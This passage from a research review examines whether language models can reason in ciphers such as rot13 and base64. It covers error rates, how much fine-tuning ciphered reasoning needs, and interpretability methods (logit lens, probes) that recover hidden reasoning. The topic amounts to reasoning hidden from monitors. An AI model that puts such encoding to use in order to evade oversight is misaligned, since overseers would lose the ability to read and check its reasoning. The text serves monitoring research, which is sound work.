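| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

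Python is far ahead on both measures, but among the five rare languages the scores don't rise with the number of repositories. Brainfuck has over 20 times as many repositories as Befunge-98 but a lower score, and models did better in Shakespeare than in Whitespace. The difficulty of the languages must explain some of this. Even adding two numbers is awkward in Brainfuck, which has no variables and works on one byte at a time.

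Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty is not the main cause, noting that AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems. That doesn't show that models can solve easy problems in a language designed to be awkward. Their comparison with Rust, a less common language in which models still do well, has a similar weakness, because Rust was designed for practical use. They acknowledge that determining the cause would require training models on controlled amounts of an artificial language of matched complexity.

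Examples seem to help more when a rare language resembles a common one. Sharma and Chopra cite *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a terse language derived from Python. This fits the Caesar results, where examples could also build on what GPT-4o had already learned.

Models with tools can now get around the problem. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, evaluated six coding agents that could run and test their programs before submitting them. The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the rare language instead of writing it directly. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, including every problem in Whitespace. When the researchers banned this strategy, accuracy fell by up to 63 percentage points. The agents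 evidently understood the rules of a rare language well enough to encode them in Python, but they were much worse at writing the language directly. A model can't use this workaround in a chain of thought without tools.

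## Can models solve problems while writing their reasoning in a cipher?

Models seem able to solve problems while reasoning in some common ciphers, though less well than in English, and researchers have tested this far less than decoding. Guo, Sleight and Roger (ICLR 2026) report that models reason better in ciphers that are common in pretraining data and that their ciphered reasoning improves only slowly with fine-tuning. Most of the other evidence is indirect and comes from tests of how accurately models write an encoding and how well they cope with mistakes when reasoning in ordinary language.

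### Two jobs at once

Suppose again that three pens cost two dollars and a model has to find the price of twelve, this time reasoning in rot13. It has to work out that twelve pens make four groups, write "sbhe tebhcf" instead of "four groups", and later read "sbhe" as 4 when it multiplies by the price. It could get the number wrong but encipher it correctly, misspell the right number, or misread a step it wrote correctly.

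Misreading matters because the written steps serve as the model's working memory. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then asked it to look up a series of the words and add their numbers. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, could do over 100. A model that couldn't read its own cipher would be in much the same position as V3, however many steps it wrote. Similarly, GPT-4 lost the benefit of its chain of thought when Prabhakar and colleagues made it write asterisks in place of the letters it was decoding.

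Solving a problem while writing in a cipher might also make each task harder. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs*, a one-week project, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning that had to rhyme or use only short words, a small vocabulary or numbers. The researchers deleted any reasoning that broke the rule and measured how often the final answer was right. The models were more accurate with nearly every kind of constrained reasoning than with none. The exception was reasoning only in numbers on non-mathematical questions, where the models often gave an intermediate number as their answer.

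The researchers guess that fitting thoughts to a constraint competes for computation with solving the problem, and that stranger constraints use more computation. If so, reasoning in a rare cipher would use more than reasoning in a common one, even for a model that could spell both perfectly. But none of the constraints they tested was a cipher. They also suspect that part of the gain came from the extra tokens rather than their meaning, so the models may not have been reasoning in the constrained text at all.

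A reader commenting on *Base64Bench* noticed that models make many more spelling mistakes when writing in base64 than they normally do, and offered two explanations. Producing the encoding might use up the model's ability to spell, in which case its other abilities should be unaffected. Or it might use up some more general capacity, in which case everything should get worse. Testing a model on both spelling and mathematics problems in base64 would help distinguish these explanations.

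### How small errors add up

If a model gets each letter right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n letters in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 99.5% accuracy per letter, a 500-letter chain of thought has no errors with probability 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%. Five hundred letters is about 100 words, and reasoning models often write thousands of words.

| Accuracy per letter | 100 letters with no error | 500 letters with no error | 2,000 letters with no error |
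|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% | Almost never |
| 99.5% | 61% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Sinha and colleagues turn the same rule around to find the length H at which the chance of a perfect run falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If mistakes are independent, a model that writes 99.5% of letters correctly in a cipher has an even chance of making a mistake within its first 138 letters, or about 30 words. To have an even chance of writing 500 letters without a mistake, it would need an accuracy of 99.86% per letter.

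The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments contradict the first. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was nearly perfect on the first step of their adding task, but within 15 turns it had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. To find out why models got worse, the researchers planted errors in the models' earlier answers. The more errors those answers contained, the more mistakes the models made later, and this happened in larger models too.

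A language model tends to continue the kind of text already in its context, so a few garbled words of rot13 could lead to more, which could hurt ciphered reasoning. Models trained to reason didn't show this effect, but I wouldn't rely on that result here.

The test deleted the models' reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. But a model halfway through a ciphered chain of thought has to read what it has already written.

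Errors might also come in clusters. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the multiplication rule is accurate only when errors are independent, which is unlikely in a model that keeps rereading its own output. At 99.5% accuracy, a 500-letter chain contains 2.5 errors on average. If those errors came in bursts of five, there would be an average of one burst for every two chains, and about 61% of chains would have no errors.

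### Why a few misspellings need not spoil the answer

The 8% is the chance of a flawless chain of thought. The chance of a right answer is much higher because most letters in a chain of thought are redundant. If a model writes "qbyyref" instead of "qbyynef", it has misspelled "dollars" as "dollers", and it can still interpret the word correctly.

Even words for numbers are fairly safe from one-letter errors, since changing one letter never turns any of the words from "one" to "ten" into another. Changing a digit does produce another number, but shift ciphers leave digits unchanged. Base64 encodes digits too, turning 1733 into "MTczMw==" and 1773 into "MTc3Mw==", so one wrong character can produce a different number that looks just as plausible.

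*Beyond Exponential Decay* cites a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. The share of letters an answer depends on is a different quantity, but as a rough illustration, if it were also 9%, only 45 of the 500 letters would be critical. A model with 99.5% accuracy per letter would get all 45 right about 80% of the time.

Models can also recover from worse damage than a misspelling. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open-weight reasoning models partway through mathematics problems that all nine could solve. In one version, they inserted random characters into the latest reasoning step until these made up a third of it, so that "write" became "wr{iteT". Each model then continued from the damaged step eight times. On most problems, most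 of the continuations reached the right answer.

When recovering from the random characters, eight of the nine models wrote 6% to 111% more than they had originally, with the largest increase in the smallest model. The ninth wrote several times as much, but it did so after every kind of interruption, including harmless ones.

The models often recovered by expressing doubt, with phrases such as "Wait, hold on". When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the content stayed the same but many of these expressions disappeared, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Models might express doubt less often in a cipher such as rot13. People usually use rot13 to hide spoilers or puzzle hints, so a model may have seen very little of it in which someone doubts a step and goes back over it. If a model's reasoning in rot13 is more confident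 as well as less accurate, it will miss mistakes that it would have caught in English. No one seems to have tested this.

The experiment was also easier for the models than reasoning in a cipher would be. The damage was confined to one step, the original letters were still there in order, and the models corrected the damage in plain English. A model writing in a cipher could make errors anywhere, including in its attempts to correct earlier ones.

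Mistakes in the question do much more harm. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four sets of questions with a typing error in one word in ten. When the errors replaced characters with their neighbours on the keyboard, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, or from 91% to 76% with its reasoning mode on. Adding "um" and "you know" barely lowered the open-weight models' accuracy, so longer text wasn't the problem.

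The size of the effect is uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points on school mathematics problems in the main test but only 5 in a follow-up with the same kind of problem and the same error rate. Damaged numbers caused most of the failures on these problems, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that errors do the most harm when the model can't recover the lost information from the rest of the prompt. By contrast, a model that garbles a step of its own reasoning can usually work it out again from the question, which is still in plain English.

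Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm from misspellings to the way they break words into unfamiliar tokens. A cipher does this to nearly every word. A model trained on a lot of rot13 will have seen pieces such as "gur" many times, while the pieces of a rot-12 text will be mostly new to it. A cipher's frequency in training data could therefore affect how well a model reads its own reasoning, apart from any effect on how well it writes it.

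### How accurately do models write base64?

*Base64Bench*, from October 2025, indicates how common encoding errors are. Models encoded and decoded 50 examples of each of 34 types of string, from common words and web addresses to random characters, for a total of 3,400 samples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 75.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 73.7% and GPT-5 at 65.8% with its minimal reasoning setting. Three newer Claude models might have done better, but they refused too often to be scored.

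The scores depended heavily on the type of string. All but the smallest models were good or perfect at encoding common words, error messages and web addresses. Llama 3.1 8B could encode some common words but no random strings, which suggests that it had memorised what those words look like in base64. Larger models could also encode random strings of moderate length. No model encoded any of the longest ones, which were thousands of characters long.

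Claude can't have memorised random strings of 130 characters, so its 42% success at encoding them and 58% at decoding them must come from something more general. The post concludes that the models have learned something like an algorithm. That seems right, but the algorithm could rely on memory. Base64 converts text three characters at a time, and the 95 characters on an English keyboard make only 857,375 groups of three. A model could memorise the conversions for many of those groups and combine them without working with bits. Comparing accuracy on random strings made of common groups with accuracy on those made of rare ones would help show how much models do this.

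Claude encoded 130 characters perfectly 42% of the time and decoded them perfectly 58% of the time. If errors are independent, that implies an accuracy per character of 99.3% for encoding and 99.6% for decoding. At those rates, Claude would encode 500 random characters without a mistake 4% of the time and decode them without a mistake 12% of the time. It would presumably do much better on a chain of thought, which is mostly ordinary English.

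One result doesn't fit the assumption that errors are independent. Claude perfectly decoded one of the 50 strings formatted like a private encryption key, which are about 1,700 characters long. At 99.6% accuracy per character, the odds of decoding any given string perfectly are roughly one in 1,200. Claude may have been lucky, or its errors may come in clusters. The strings also had a standard header, which would have made part of each one easier to decode.

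Most models decoded better than they encoded, so a model may be able to read a step of ciphered reasoning that it can't reliably write.

Some mistakes in base64 do more damage than others. The base64 for "Stay here!" is "U3RheSBoZXJlIQ==". Changing the fourth character from "h" to "i" turns "Stay" into "Stby". But leaving out the third character shifts all the later ones into the wrong groups, so the decoded text begins "Sx^H" and stays garbled to the end. In rot13, leaving out a letter loses only that letter. Models may handle missing characters in base64 better than a decoding program does, though. The commenter who noticed the spelling mistakes also found that such shifts barely affect models, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could read most of a corrupted passage.

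### Adding numbers in base64

In *LLMs Understand Base64* (Hartmann, 2024), chat models correctly answered "What is 2 + 3?" when the question was in base64, but a sum that easy doesn't need a chain of thought.

Nihal Jain tested reasoning more directly by comparing how well GPT-4o added when it wrote its chain of thought in English and in base64. *Base64Bench*, apparently describing the same test, reports that GPT-4o's ability to add falls "pretty drastically" when it reasons in base64.

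Addition is a hard test of reasoning in Base64 because the steps consist mostly of numbers. The step "4 + 8 = 12" becomes "NCArIDggPSAxMg==", in which the 1 and the 2 of "12" are encoded in separate three-character groups. Since the same number can look different in different places, a model can't just learn one code for each number, and it can't use its knowledge of English to guess a digit it has misread.

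GPT-4o's accuracy could therefore have fallen because it miswrote the numbers, misread them, or had less capacity for the sums while encoding. Decoding its steps would help distinguish these causes. If the decoded steps contain errors such as "4 + 8 = 13", the model either miscalculated or miswrote a digit. If the steps are all correct but the answer is wrong, it probably misread them.

The drop in performance from English to base64 also doesn't show whether the base64 steps helped. That would take a comparison with the no-reasoning baseline. Jain's test uses only base64, a common encoding, so it can't show whether GPT-4o would have done worse in a rarer one.

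### How thin the evidence is

Researchers have tested decoding on dozens of models, with all 25 Caesar shifts and many other ciphers, and some experiments include thousands of items. Much less work has directly tested reasoning in a cipher, mainly the ICLR paper, Jain's test of one model on one kind of problem, and a few attempts in rot13. *Base64Bench* measures transcription, and the experiments with typing errors and damaged steps used plain English. These studies make it plausible that a model could reason in a cipher despite occasional mistakes, but they can't show how often models succeed.

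One reason for the shortage may be that many models can't be made to reason in a cipher by prompting alone. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku could respond correctly to prompts asking for rot13 reasoning, but four open-weight models couldn't write legible rot13 even for "What is the capital of Hawaii?" The researchers therefore had to fine-tune a model to do it.

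## How much fine-tuning does it take to reason in a cipher as well as in plain text?

Teaching a model to reason in a cipher can take a lot of data, even when the cipher is common. One study used 85,500 examples to get a model to reason in rot13. Its results don't show whether the model then reasoned as well as it had in English, which would require comparing its accuracy in rot13 with its accuracy without reasoning and its accuracy when reasoning in plain text.

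### Measuring recovery

Recovery is the share of the gap between the two baselines that a model closes when it reasons in the cipher after training:

recovery = (accuracy in the cipher − no-reasoning baseline) / (plain-text baseline − no-reasoning baseline)

A value of 0% means that reasoning in the cipher is no better than answering immediately, and 100% means that it is as good as reasoning in English. The table uses invented numbers for a model that scores 80% when it reasons in plain text and 30% without reasoning, a gap of 50 points.

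| Invented number of training examples | Accuracy in a common cipher | Recovery | Accuracy in a rare cipher | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 75% | 90% | 65% | 70% |

Reaching 70% recovery takes 100,000 fine-tuning examples in the rare cipher, but only between 1,000 and 10,000 in the common one. Comparing improvement alone would hide this difference, because training adds 70 points of recovery in the rare cipher and 60 in the common one, which starts higher and has less room to improve.

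Dividing accuracy in the cipher by accuracy in plain text is simpler but can be badly misleading. The imaginary Model A from the first section has a ratio of 40%, but its recovery is only 4% (2 of 50 points).

Fine-tuning can also change the baselines. A model trained on thousands of enciphered solutions may get better at the problems themselves or worse at reasoning in English. The fairest plain-text baseline is therefore a second copy of the model, trained on the same solutions in English.

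### 85,500 examples of rot13

The study that used 85,500 examples is *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, by Ching Fang and Samuel Marks. They wanted a model with unreadable reasoning so they could test ways of decoding it from the model's internal states. Prompting had worked only on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights aren't public. It had failed on the four open-weight models, even when the prompt included the rot13 alphabet and a worked example. So they fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight reasoning model with 70 billion parameters.

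Fang and Marks fine-tuned the model on its own responses to real users' prompts, which came from a public set of chatbot conversations. They used a program to convert the reasoning to rot13 and left the final answers in plain text. Because the model had generated the responses itself, it had little to learn from them except the cipher. Training took two passes through the 85,500 examples, which lasted about 25 hours on five GPUs.

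They cut each response off at 2,048 tokens, so one pass covered at most 85,500 × 2,048 tokens, or about 175 million. The prompts add up to 17 million more. The real total is presumably lower, since some responses would have been shorter. Rot13 also needs more tokens than English for the same text. Maskey and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.48 for the Caesar cipher, and at that ratio 175 million tokens of rot13 would hold as much text as about 71 million tokens of English.

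Fang and Marks then tested the model on 50 two-step questions. One asks for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, which requires identifying Sally Ride and then California to reach "Sacramento". The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. The right person appeared in its reasoning 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time, allowing for small misspellings. Misspellings were common but didn't seem to affect accuracy, which fits the idea that a chain of thought can still work with a fair number of wrong letters.

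The study gives neither baseline for these questions, so we can't calculate recovery. If the original model scored 90% when it reasoned in English and 20% when it answered immediately, a score of 72% would be a recovery of 74%. But a model this large might answer many of the questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. If it scored 70% when it answered immediately, the recovery would be only 10%.

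The 72% is also imprecise because it comes from only 50 questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 83%. The answer key contains mistakes too. It gives New York as the birthplace of Elizabeth Blackwell, who was born in England, and Georgia as that of Ralph Bunche, who was born in Detroit, so even a perfect reasoner would lose marks. A plain-text baseline marked with the same key would largely correct for these mistakes.

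The 72% doesn't show that the ciphered reasoning helped the model answer. This doesn't matter for the study's purpose, since Fang and Marks needed a model that reasoned in rot13 and they got one.

### Why did a common cipher need training at all?

Four capable models couldn't reason in rot13 on request, even though it is by far the most common shift cipher online. One likely reason is that most rot13 text is short hints and spoilers, so a model's pretraining data could contain a great deal of rot13 but no examples of anyone working through a problem in it.

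Habit may matter too, because developers train reasoning models on chains of thought in ordinary language, mostly English, and the models tend to stick to it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) gave a reasoning model 1,000 questions in Greek. The model answered about 73% correctly, so it clearly understood Greek, but none of its chains of thought were mainly in Greek. After fine-tuning on about 118,000 examples, half of them with written-out reasoning, it reasoned in Greek about 98% of the time.

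It might not take much data to break a model's habit of reasoning in plain text. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that training on 100 examples made models more likely to reason in the user's language, although their accuracy still suffered. If ciphers work the same way, a model could start writing its reasoning in rot13 long before it reasons well in it.

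I doubt that habit is the main problem with rot13, though. One of the models that failed, Llama 3.3 70B, isn't a reasoning model, and the models' rot13 wasn't legible. They seem to have lacked skill in the cipher as well as the tendency to use it.

### What one cipher can't show

Fang and Marks trained one model on one cipher, rot13, with one amount of data. They didn't test a rarer cipher, so their result can't show whether rarer ciphers need more training. It also can't show how much data rot13 needs, because 5,000 examples might have worked just as well.

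In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model to reason in an invented code and found it relatively hard to keep accuracy high. This isn't a fair comparison with rot13, because the model and tasks were different.

A fair comparison would train copies of one model on several ciphers that are equally hard but not equally common, such as Atbash and its shifted versions. Varying the amount of training data for each cipher would show how many examples the model needs to recover a fixed share of its plain-text performance.

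A comparison between ciphers would also need repeated runs. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. With baselines 50 points apart, that 7.7-point spread would change recovery by about 15 points, enough to make two equally difficult ciphers look quite different. They estimate that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 runs per condition.

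### Base64 was easier to learn than a list of names

In informal experiments, AI safety researcher Fabien Roger fine-tuned models to write in several encodings, including base64, text with a space between every letter, and a code that replaced each character with a name from a fixed list. The models learned base64 and spaced letters much more easily than the name code, even though tokenizers split those two encodings about as badly or worse.

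This is what we would expect if frequency matters, because base64 and spaced-out letters both appear online and the list of names doesn't. But the models also learned base64 with a space between every character more easily, and that scheme must be rare. A model that has already learned base64 only has to add the spaces. Ease of learning may therefore depend on how close a scheme is to something the model has already learned, rather than on how often that exact scheme appears.

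Apart from frequency, the names might also be hard because the model has already learned other meanings for them and has to learn to treat them as letters. Roger found the result confusing and thought it might come from a mistake in the experiment. The models also had to learn several encodings at once and use whichever one the prompt specified. Switching between them could have caused some of the difficulty, though that wouldn't obviously explain why the names were harder than the rest.

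### Scaling laws for transfer

Researchers had a way to put numbers on this kind of question before anyone was training models to reason in ciphers. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size or its training data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much pretraining on English helps a model learn the programming language Python. They fine-tuned pretrained models on Python and worked out how much extra Python an untrained model of the same size would have needed to predict Python code equally well. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it follows a simple formula:

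D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of non-embedding parameters in the model. The other three numbers come from fitting the formula to the experiments.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half English text, half code in other programming languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the first row gives a D_T of about 140 million characters. By this estimate, pretraining on English helped as much as adding nearly 500 times the Python used in fine-tuning, though the figure measured in the experiment was closer to 1,000 times. Because α is small, doubling the fine-tuning data raises D_T by only 13%.

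Adding related code to the pretraining data made k 11 times as large. A common cipher should have a larger k than a rare one for the same reason, and the formula implies that this could greatly reduce the amount of fine-tuning needed. Suppose a model needs the equivalent of a billion characters of practice to reason well in a cipher, and a million characters of fine-tuning are enough for a common cipher because pretraining supplies the rest. A rare cipher with the same α but a k one tenth as large would need about 680 million characters of fine-tuning. Extra fine-tuning data increases the transfer from pretraining so slowly that the model would have to learn most of the rare cipher from scratch.

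These numbers are invented, and the last one falls outside the range where the formula fits well, which is when fine-tuning data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues also measured how well models predict text, not how often they solve problems, and they tested only Python. I trust the direction of the prediction more than its size.

The formula also doesn't specify how k depends on frequency, but one of their side experiments bears on this. Before any fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had been trained only on Python, in an amount equal to 0.3% of their pretraining text. To test whether stray Python in that text was responsible, the researchers added another 0.3%. This should have doubled the effective amount of Python if the models had been learning only from Python itself, but the effective amount rose 4.5-fold. A little direct exposure helped a model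 that also knew English as much as several times that amount of Python would have helped on its own. If the same is true of ciphers, even a cipher that makes up a tiny share of the web could need much less fine-tuning than a new one.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a formula with a "transfer gap", which represents the part of the difficulty that remains however long pretraining lasts:

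loss = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, G is the transfer gap and E is the error that no amount of training can remove. The exponents differ from those in the earlier formula. Among five datasets, the gap was largest for an invented encyclopedia, at 2.57, and smallest for recent mathematics papers, at 0.17.

Rarity alone may not give a cipher a large gap. The genome of a house cat looks nothing like English, but its gap was only 0.55. Barnett suggests this is because a genome has little structure for a model to learn. Comparing two shifts of the same English text would avoid this problem, because they have exactly the same structure.

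### Learning to reason in a new language

Research on human languages gives a rough idea of how much fine-tuning a model might need, depending on how often a cipher appears in its training data. This is only an analogy, since a new language has its own words and grammar, while a cipher such as rot13 is English with different letters.

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, grouped nine languages by how common they are in mC4, a multilingual version of C4. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 chains of thought in English and had it solve math problems in each language. It got 94.6% right when it reasoned in English, 89.2% in French, 30.0% in Telugu and 21.2% in Swahili. By their measure, it recovered 65.6% of its English performance on average, but that measure is the simple ratio that overstated Model A's performance.

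They also fine-tuned copies of the model on 1,000 chains of thought in the language they were testing. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, using 1,000 examples in Telugu instead of 20,000 in English raised accuracy in Telugu from 15.5% to 34.0%. The same swap lowered accuracy in French from 66.2% to 59.5%. A little training in the language itself therefore helped most where the model had learned least in pretraining, but accuracy in Telugu was still far below the 71.1% in English. Rare ciphers might follow the same pattern, with large gains from the first thousand examples but accuracy still far below that in plain text.

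With more data, a model can come close to its original accuracy. On Greek mathematics problems, one of the models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained scored 83.3% when reasoning in Greek, compared with 92.9% before training, when it reasoned mostly in English. Much of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. Among correctly formatted answers, the model scored 95.8% after training and 96.0% before. This comparison may favour easier questions, and there is no baseline for answering without reasoning. Greek is also far more common online than any cipher, so the same amount of fine-tuning data might improve reasoning in rot13 much less.

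A cipher may not be much easier to learn than Greek, even though it keeps English grammar and word order, because it changes nearly every token. In *Oolong* (2022), models mostly recovered from changes to English word order after further pretraining on 15 million tokens, but relearning what each token meant was much harder with little data.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found another possible obstacle. They pretrained models on two copies of English that used different tokens for the same words, and added invented facts to the training text. Seeing a fact in one copy didn't help the models recall it in the other. The result was the same when the copies shared one set of tokens with the meanings shuffled between them, much as in a substitution cipher. In a similar experiment by Schäfer and colleagues, skill at predicting text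 did carry over between copies, so facts may be harder to transfer than general language skill.

A model doesn't have to relearn every fact in the cipher during fine-tuning before it can reason with those facts. If it did, no realistic number of examples would be enough. The rot13 model, for example, could write in rot13 that Sally Ride came from California after training on ordinary chatbot conversations. Unlike the models in the pretraining experiments, it already knew English well when it began training on the cipher, and Fang and Marks found that its internal states still matched English words while it wrote in rot13.

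## What does a model compute internally while it reasons in rot13?

A model reasoning in rot13 seems to choose each word in something close to English and encipher it only in its last layers. The main evidence comes from *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, in which Fang and Marks fine-tuned a model on 85,500 examples and examined its activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way to the next token. If other ciphers work the same way, a cipher's rarity in training data may mostly affect how well a model reads and writes it, and do less harm to the reasoning in between.

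### How the logit lens works

The logit lens shows which token a model would write if it stopped computing partway through its layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, describe the process for Llama-2, a family of open-weight models from Meta:

1. The model represents the latest token as a vector, a list of 8,192 numbers in the largest version.
2. Each layer adds something to this vector without changing its length.
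3. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by its output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit.
4. The model turns the scores into probabilities. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score.

The lens applies steps 3 and 4 to the vector from a middle layer. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers and the vocabulary had only two tokens, "state" and "fg". The token "fg" is the start of "fgngr", which is "state" in rot13. The row for "state" is (3, 0), and the row for "fg" is (0, 3).

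| Invented example | Vector | Score for "state" | Score for "fg" | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (2, 1) | 6 | 3 | "state", 95% |
| Last layer | (1, 2) | 3 | 6 | "fg", 95% |

This model writes "fg", but the lens shows that it was closer to "state" earlier on.

The lens can miss a lot. Wendler and colleagues point out that a vector can hold information that doesn't point towards any token and so has no effect on the scores. A layer may therefore be doing something useful even when its reading is garbled.

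### English words near layer 58

Fang and Marks applied the lens to the model's enciphered reasoning on their 50 two-step questions. For each word, they measured the probability the lens gave to its English translation. This probability was low at layer 40 and peaked around layer 58 of the model's 80 layers.

In one question, the model had to name the capital of the state where the US president in 1905 was born. At layer 40, the lens produced mostly fragments, such as "autiful" and "ahoma", with an occasional "Roosevelt". At layer 58, after the researchers dropped low-scoring tokens, the output began "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". The "190" is the first of the model's two tokens for 1905. The model had written all of these words in rot13.

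### Probes for people and states

Fang and Marks also tested activation probes, each built to detect one chosen concept. To make a probe for Sally Ride, they gave the model her name in plain English, recorded its activations at the last token, and subtracted its activations for random words. They then measured how closely the direction of the resulting vector matched that of the model's activations at each token of its rot13 reasoning.

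The match was strongest where the rot13 text mentioned the concept, so the model represents "Fnyyl Evqr" much as it represents "Sally Ride". This would be surprising if the model treated rot13 as a separate language.

The probes worked best around layer 20, much earlier than the lens. At layer 20 the model may still be interpreting what it has just written, and by layer 58 it may be choosing what to write next. The lens can detect only that choice, because it decodes activations as predictions of the next token. Probes can detect only what researchers decide in advance to look for.

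### Reconstructing the whole chain of thought

The lens produces a rough list of words, so Fang and Marks used a small language model, Llama 8B, to turn each list into readable paragraphs. They told it the transcript was corrupted but didn't mention a cipher. A larger model, Llama 70B, then compared the result with the true reasoning and graded the similarity from 0 to 10.

They used two baselines for the grades. The first was the grade for transcripts from two randomly chosen questions. All 50 questions ask for the capital of a state where somebody was born or died, so even unrelated transcripts have a lot in common. The second was the grade for the raw rot13 text, which would be high if the grader could read the cipher.

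Layer 58 gave much better reconstructions than layer 40. Averaging over several layers around layer 58 barely helped, but dropping low-scoring tokens improved the reconstructions' grades significantly. Fang and Marks conclude that the method is surprisingly effective at recovering the model's reasoning.

The method doesn't use the cipher's rule, but the researchers did use the rule to identify layer 58 as the best layer, by comparing the lens's output with the decoded text. Someone facing an unknown cipher would have to choose a layer another way, perhaps by looking for the most coherent English. That seems feasible, given how different the lens's output looks at layers 40 and 58.

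The reconstructions also contain errors that could mislead a reader. In the Sally Ride example, Llama 8B added that she was born in 1951, which is true but appears in neither the model's reasoning nor the lens's output. It also gave her birthplace as Sacramento, when the model had given only California.

Another error is harder to interpret. On a question about the secretary of state in 2009, the model wrote only about Hillary Clinton, but the lens repeatedly produced "Cond", which Llama 8B expanded into a claim that Condoleezza Rice held the job that year. Rice did hold it until January 2009, so the model may have considered her without writing her name. If so, the lens output contains something that the decoded rot13 does not. "Cond" could also be noise, and the transcript alone isn't enough to tell.

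### Multilingual models do something similar

Researchers had already found this pattern in human languages. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", the French for "flower". The lens showed "flower" in the middle layers and the Chinese word at the end. Llama-2's pretraining text was about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese. In the 80-layer version, English dominated from about layer 41 to layer 70, a range that includes the layer where English was clearest in the rot13 model.

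The language that a model's middle-layer representations most resemble depends on its training data. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese, had middle-layer representations closer to Chinese even when it processed English text. BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed no clearly dominant language. The effect also extends to arithmetic. When Llama-3 had to complete a sum written in digits, its middle-layer representations were close to the English words for numbers.

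Wu and colleagues also tested whether these English-like states affect what the model writes. They took the difference between Llama-3's activations for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to a middle layer while the model wrote in Spanish or Chinese. This changed the text's sentiment about as well as a difference computed from Spanish or Chinese words did. Fang and Marks didn't run a similar test, so their results show that English is present in the middle layers but not that the model's rot13 output depends on it.

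Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers work with abstract concepts, which lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English in training. Saying that the model "thinks in English" is therefore probably too strong. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that models writing in other languages often routed nouns and verbs through English, but mostly not words such as "the". The rot13 transcripts fit this pattern, since "the" and "of" are largely missing from them even at layers where the nouns are clear. The amount of routing also varied by model in Schut, Gal and Farquhar's study. When writing Mandarin, Gemma 2 27B routed 71% of words through English, while Aya 23 35B, which was trained on many more languages, routed only 41%.

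A later paper, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), also supports the idea of a shared internal space. It uses a different tool, *cross-layer transcoders*, which break activations down into simpler features, and reports representations common to several languages that the model later converts into a particular language.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, studied reasoning models on mathematics problems in 11 languages. The lens showed the right answer emerging across the layers similarly in every language, along a path close to the English one. But the models were more capable in some languages than in others. The researchers cut chains of thought short and scored how often a model could give the right answer before writing it down. On school problems, the largest model scored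 0.53 in English but 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems, it scored 0.06 or less in every language, so it depended much more on its written steps.

### Where would a cipher's rarity matter?

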